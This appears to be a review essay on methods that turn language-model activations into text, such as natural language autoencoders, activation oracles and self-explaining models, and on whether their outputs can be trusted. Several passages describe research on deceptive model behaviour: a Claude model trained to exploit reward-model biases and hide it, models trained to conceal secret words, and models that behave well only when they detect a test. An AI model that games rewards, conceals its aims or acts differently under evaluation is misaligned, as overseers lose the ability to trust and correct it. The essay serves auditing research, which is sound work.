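Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text describes the activation accurately.

In the bank example, the verbalizer could produce the word "plum" for 2 and "anchor" for 8. Once the reconstructor learned this code, it would recover every activation exactly and the score would be 1, although neither word describes anything. The code could also consist of readable but false sentences. If the verbalizer produced "her income is high" for 2 and "her income is low" for 8, the reconstructor could learn to map each sentence back to its number, and the score would again be 1.

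Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. These tests would probably detect "plum", since replacing the word with "purple fruit" would break the code, but they would not detect the reversed sentences, because a reconstructor that turned "her income is high" into 2 would probably do the same with "she earns a lot".

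A second reconstructor, trained separately from the verbalizer, would detect these private codes. It would turn "her income is high" into 8 when the activation was 2, so the squared error would be 36 and the score would fall from 1 to −3. Dingeto used this check on small networks trained on artificial stories and market scenes, whose contents were known exactly. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. The original reconstructor's output depended on between 53% and 89% of the claims in the coded positions, but an independent reconstructor's output depended on only 8% to 23%. The true claims passed the test with both reconstructors. Dingeto did not find such codes in the Qwen verbalizer, where most of the missing details seem to have been absent from the activation itself.

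Even an independent reconstructor cannot check everything a text contains. Šekrst and Geld imagine a text claiming that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the activation, and the second gives its role. A reconstructor may need only the first, so replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might hardly affect the score. Šekrst and Geld compare such a text to a witness's description that helps the police pick out a suspect but doesn't establish what the suspect did.

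The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose the text is "her income is low, so the application will fail". An honest reconstructor would produce 2 from it whether or not the decision depended on income. To find out whether it did, engineers would have to change the activation from 2 to 8 and see whether the network accepted the application.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiments with the mouse and the reward are tests of this kind, but point out that the evidence came from changing the target model's activations, not from the reconstruction score. They are less impressed by the evidence about evaluations, because the activation that clearly differs between tests and ordinary use might represent the artificial style of the questions instead of a belief that someone is testing the model. They conclude that auditors lack independent checks where they most need them, because a deployed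 model comes with no record of its hidden aims or beliefs.

They are right about the score, but this conclusion seems too strong, because they suggest a suitable check themselves. Auditors can edit the clause about a test, convert both versions into activations and use the difference to steer the model. If the model behaves well only because it represents a situation as a test, steering it away from that representation should make it behave worse. The result wouldn't settle whether the model has beliefs, but it would test the claim that matters for safety. Still, Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), goes further than the evidence when it describes turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

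### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model they had trained to play Taboo. That model had to get the user to guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. Using the model's activations, the oracle described the aim of the game and named the word.

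An auditor can ask an oracle about whatever she wants to know, whereas a verbalizer's text may not mention it. But the question can suggest the answer. If she asks whether the target model represents the user as Russian, the oracle might produce a plausible "yes" that has little to do with the activation. A text that mentions Russian without prompting is therefore better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, its answer included a made-up reason about making a brand name memorable.

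In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) filtered out some of the invented answers by putting the same question to an oracle ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Answers that passed the filter were right 94.3% of the time, though fewer than one item in five passed. The filter is useful for secret words, where researchers can measure how well it works, but on other questions an oracle might give the same wrong answer ten times.

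### Reading the activation or guessing the text

An oracle's answer about an activation can be correct without being informative about the target model. An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so the oracle might in effect infer the text and answer from that. Its answer would then reveal nothing about the target model that people could not learn by reading the text themselves.

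Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with an early activation oracle and with Patchscopes, a method that needs no special training. They used questions from earlier evaluations of such methods, such as what the currency of a given country is. With Llama 3, the oracle was right 64% of the time on average, and so was an ordinary copy of the model that received only the text. With Ministral, the text-only copy did better, by 68% to 61%. The researchers then trained a separate network to recover the text from the activations, and on most of these tasks a model that saw only the recovered text did about as well as the oracle.

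They needed questions that the text could not answer, so they invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, and taught these facts to the target model only. Neither method got any answers right, although the target model had learned the facts. Then they taught the facts to the describing model only. The oracle gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time, although both methods should have scored zero because the target model knew nothing about these people. The activation probably showed which person the text was about, and the oracle supplied the food from its own knowledge.

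The same doubt applies to one of the most striking results from natural language autoencoders, which these experiments did not cover. Anthropic's researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers then taught the model to exploit these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor that used a verbalizer could find out that the model was exploiting known biases, even without access to the training data, and some of the verbalizer's texts named the Oxford study.

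But this verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the study. It might have received an activation only about chocolate and added the study from what it had learned. That would hardly matter to the auditor, because the knowledge came from the altered model either way, but it would matter to anyone who wants to know what the activation contained and whether the model used it when writing the recipe.

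### Attempts to rule out guessing

The most convincing remedy so far is to compare two models on the same text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave the same prompt to one of these models and to the original model it was made from, subtracted one activation from the other, and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The prompt could not reveal the secret, and the verbalizer had learned from the original model, which had not been trained to conceal it. The descriptions still contained the secret word for most of the models. The most informative activations came from positions before the user's message, when the altered model had not yet produced any words.

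Blasi Núñez and colleagues used analogies to test whether a verbalizer trained on whole activations can also describe differences between them. They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and looked for "queen" in the verbalizer's text. Over thousands of such sums, the expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of the texts when the activations came from the words themselves, and the subtracted word hardly ever appeared. The method needs an original model for comparison, and it describes what further training changed, not how either model works. It was less successful than the best existing methods at detecting models that had picked up harmful behaviour from narrow training.

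Bauer and colleagues changed the training questions instead. They had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. They then trained an oracle to answer it using only activations from the first part. These questions raised the average score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. With other changes, such as supplying activations from five layers instead of one, the score reached 0.44. The oracles' answers still often contained made-up claims, and in many cases people could learn as much by reading the target model's reasoning.

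In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one network to turn an activation into an explicit guess at the source text, and a separate model to answer questions using only that guess. If an answer is wrong, people can check whether the mistake was already in the guess. The method recovered the gist of a text up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best competing method, and details up to 9.3 points more often. This doesn't answer the objection, because the tests measure only how well the method recovers the source text.

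Dingeto proposes training the target model so that a simple formula can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In a small pretrained language model, a verbalizer was right about the chosen facts only 44% to 46% of the time, but it was almost never right without this training. Researchers can also use the formula to check the verbalizer. When an adversary rewrote texts so that they contained lies but still reconstructed well, the formula could usually be used to distinguish the lies from true claims, whereas a formula fitted to the unaltered model did no better than chance. However, researchers have to choose the facts in advance, and the training changes the model. A bank could therefore use this method when it builds a network, but not to explain a refusal by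 a network it already has.

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give the describing model a smaller role, using it only to propose phrases such as "black hole". They compute an activation for each phrase and rank the phrases by how well they match the actual activation. When they swap one concept's activation for another's, the target model's answer tends to change accordingly. The right phrase ranked in the top ten for 37% or 55% of the test sentences, depending on the version. The method often fails because the language model did not propose the right phrase.

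### Models that explain themselves

A verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this gives it an advantage. (Belinda Li led this study, and Millicent Li led the study with the invented people.) They trained several models, including a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions about Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the copy with the others.

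There were three types of question:

1. **What does a feature respond to?** The explaining model receives a feature, such as one found by a sparse autoencoder, and has to describe the inputs that activate it. If these are Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good answer is "city names".
2. **What would happen if someone replaced an activation?** The target model might be completing "Paris is the capital of" when researchers insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model has to predict whether the output would change, and to what.
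3. **Which parts of the input matter?** If a quiz question includes the hint that the answer is B, the explaining model has to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

The researchers got the correct answers to the second and third types by running the experiments on the target model. For the first, they used labels from an automated method derived from OpenAI's work on neurons. They trained the explaining models on some features and tested them on others, and also on whole activations, which were not used in training. The table gives their scores out of 100. For new features, a language model judged how similar the descriptions were to the labels. For whole activations, the score measures how well the descriptions predicted real activity.

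| Explaining model | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy of the target) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B (earlier version) | 77 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (trained further to follow instructions) | 77 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (much larger relative) | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3 8B (unrelated model) | 70 | 21 |
| No explaining model, only the label of the most similar known feature | 59 | 39 |

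The copy did much better than the unrelated model, and better than the larger, more capable one, especially on whole activations. Li and colleagues report a similar advantage for the other two types of question. They call this privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own internal computations more accurately than other models can. But models closely related to the target did about as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from computing similarly to the target rather than from being the same model.

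The explaining model here is a copy of the target that further training has altered, while the target stays fixed. This partly answers the worry behind Grimsley's dilemma, that a model offered as its own explanation is identical to what it has to explain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly self-explanation. More importantly, the explanation is a short statement, such as "without the hint, the answer would change from B to C", rather than either of the models. A model can make a true or false statement about a network like itself, just as a person can about human memory.

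The explainer network also learns to produce only the results of particular experiments. To explain how the target model answers quiz questions, someone would still have to find a pattern in those results, or propose an algorithm and test it.

### Where the regress stops

None of these methods explains the network that writes the explanations. As with the Frogger commentator, this is harmless if people can understand the explanations and have good reason to trust them. A sentence about rabbits or incomes is easy to understand, so whether this is harmless depends on how well people can check that the sentence is correct.

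OpenAI tests its descriptions of neurons by comparing a scoring model's predictions with the neurons' real activity. The scoring model may be opaque, but its predictions can be shown to be wrong. A description that passes is a reasonable guide to when the neuron is active, though not to what it does for the rest of the network. The self-explaining models' answers to the second and third types of question can be tested better, because researchers can run the experiment and see what the target model does. Their descriptions of features are less certain, because an automated method wrote the labels that count as correct.

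A natural language autoencoder could reconstruct activations well and still produce misleading text, because its verbalizer and reconstructor could share a code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. There is reason to trust the text in particular cases, when researchers edit it and the target model's behaviour changes as the edit implies, or when the verbalizer reveals a planted secret that could not be inferred from the prompt. Activation oracles have also revealed planted secrets, but their answers to leading questions need separate evidence.

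In practice, the chain often includes further networks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one language model to judge which claims in the verbalizer's texts were false, and another grader to decide which texts referred to an evaluation. This could have led to the endless series of black boxes that Grimsley feared. For the second grader, two of the researchers avoided this by reading 186 of the texts themselves, and their judgments matched the grader's on 97%.
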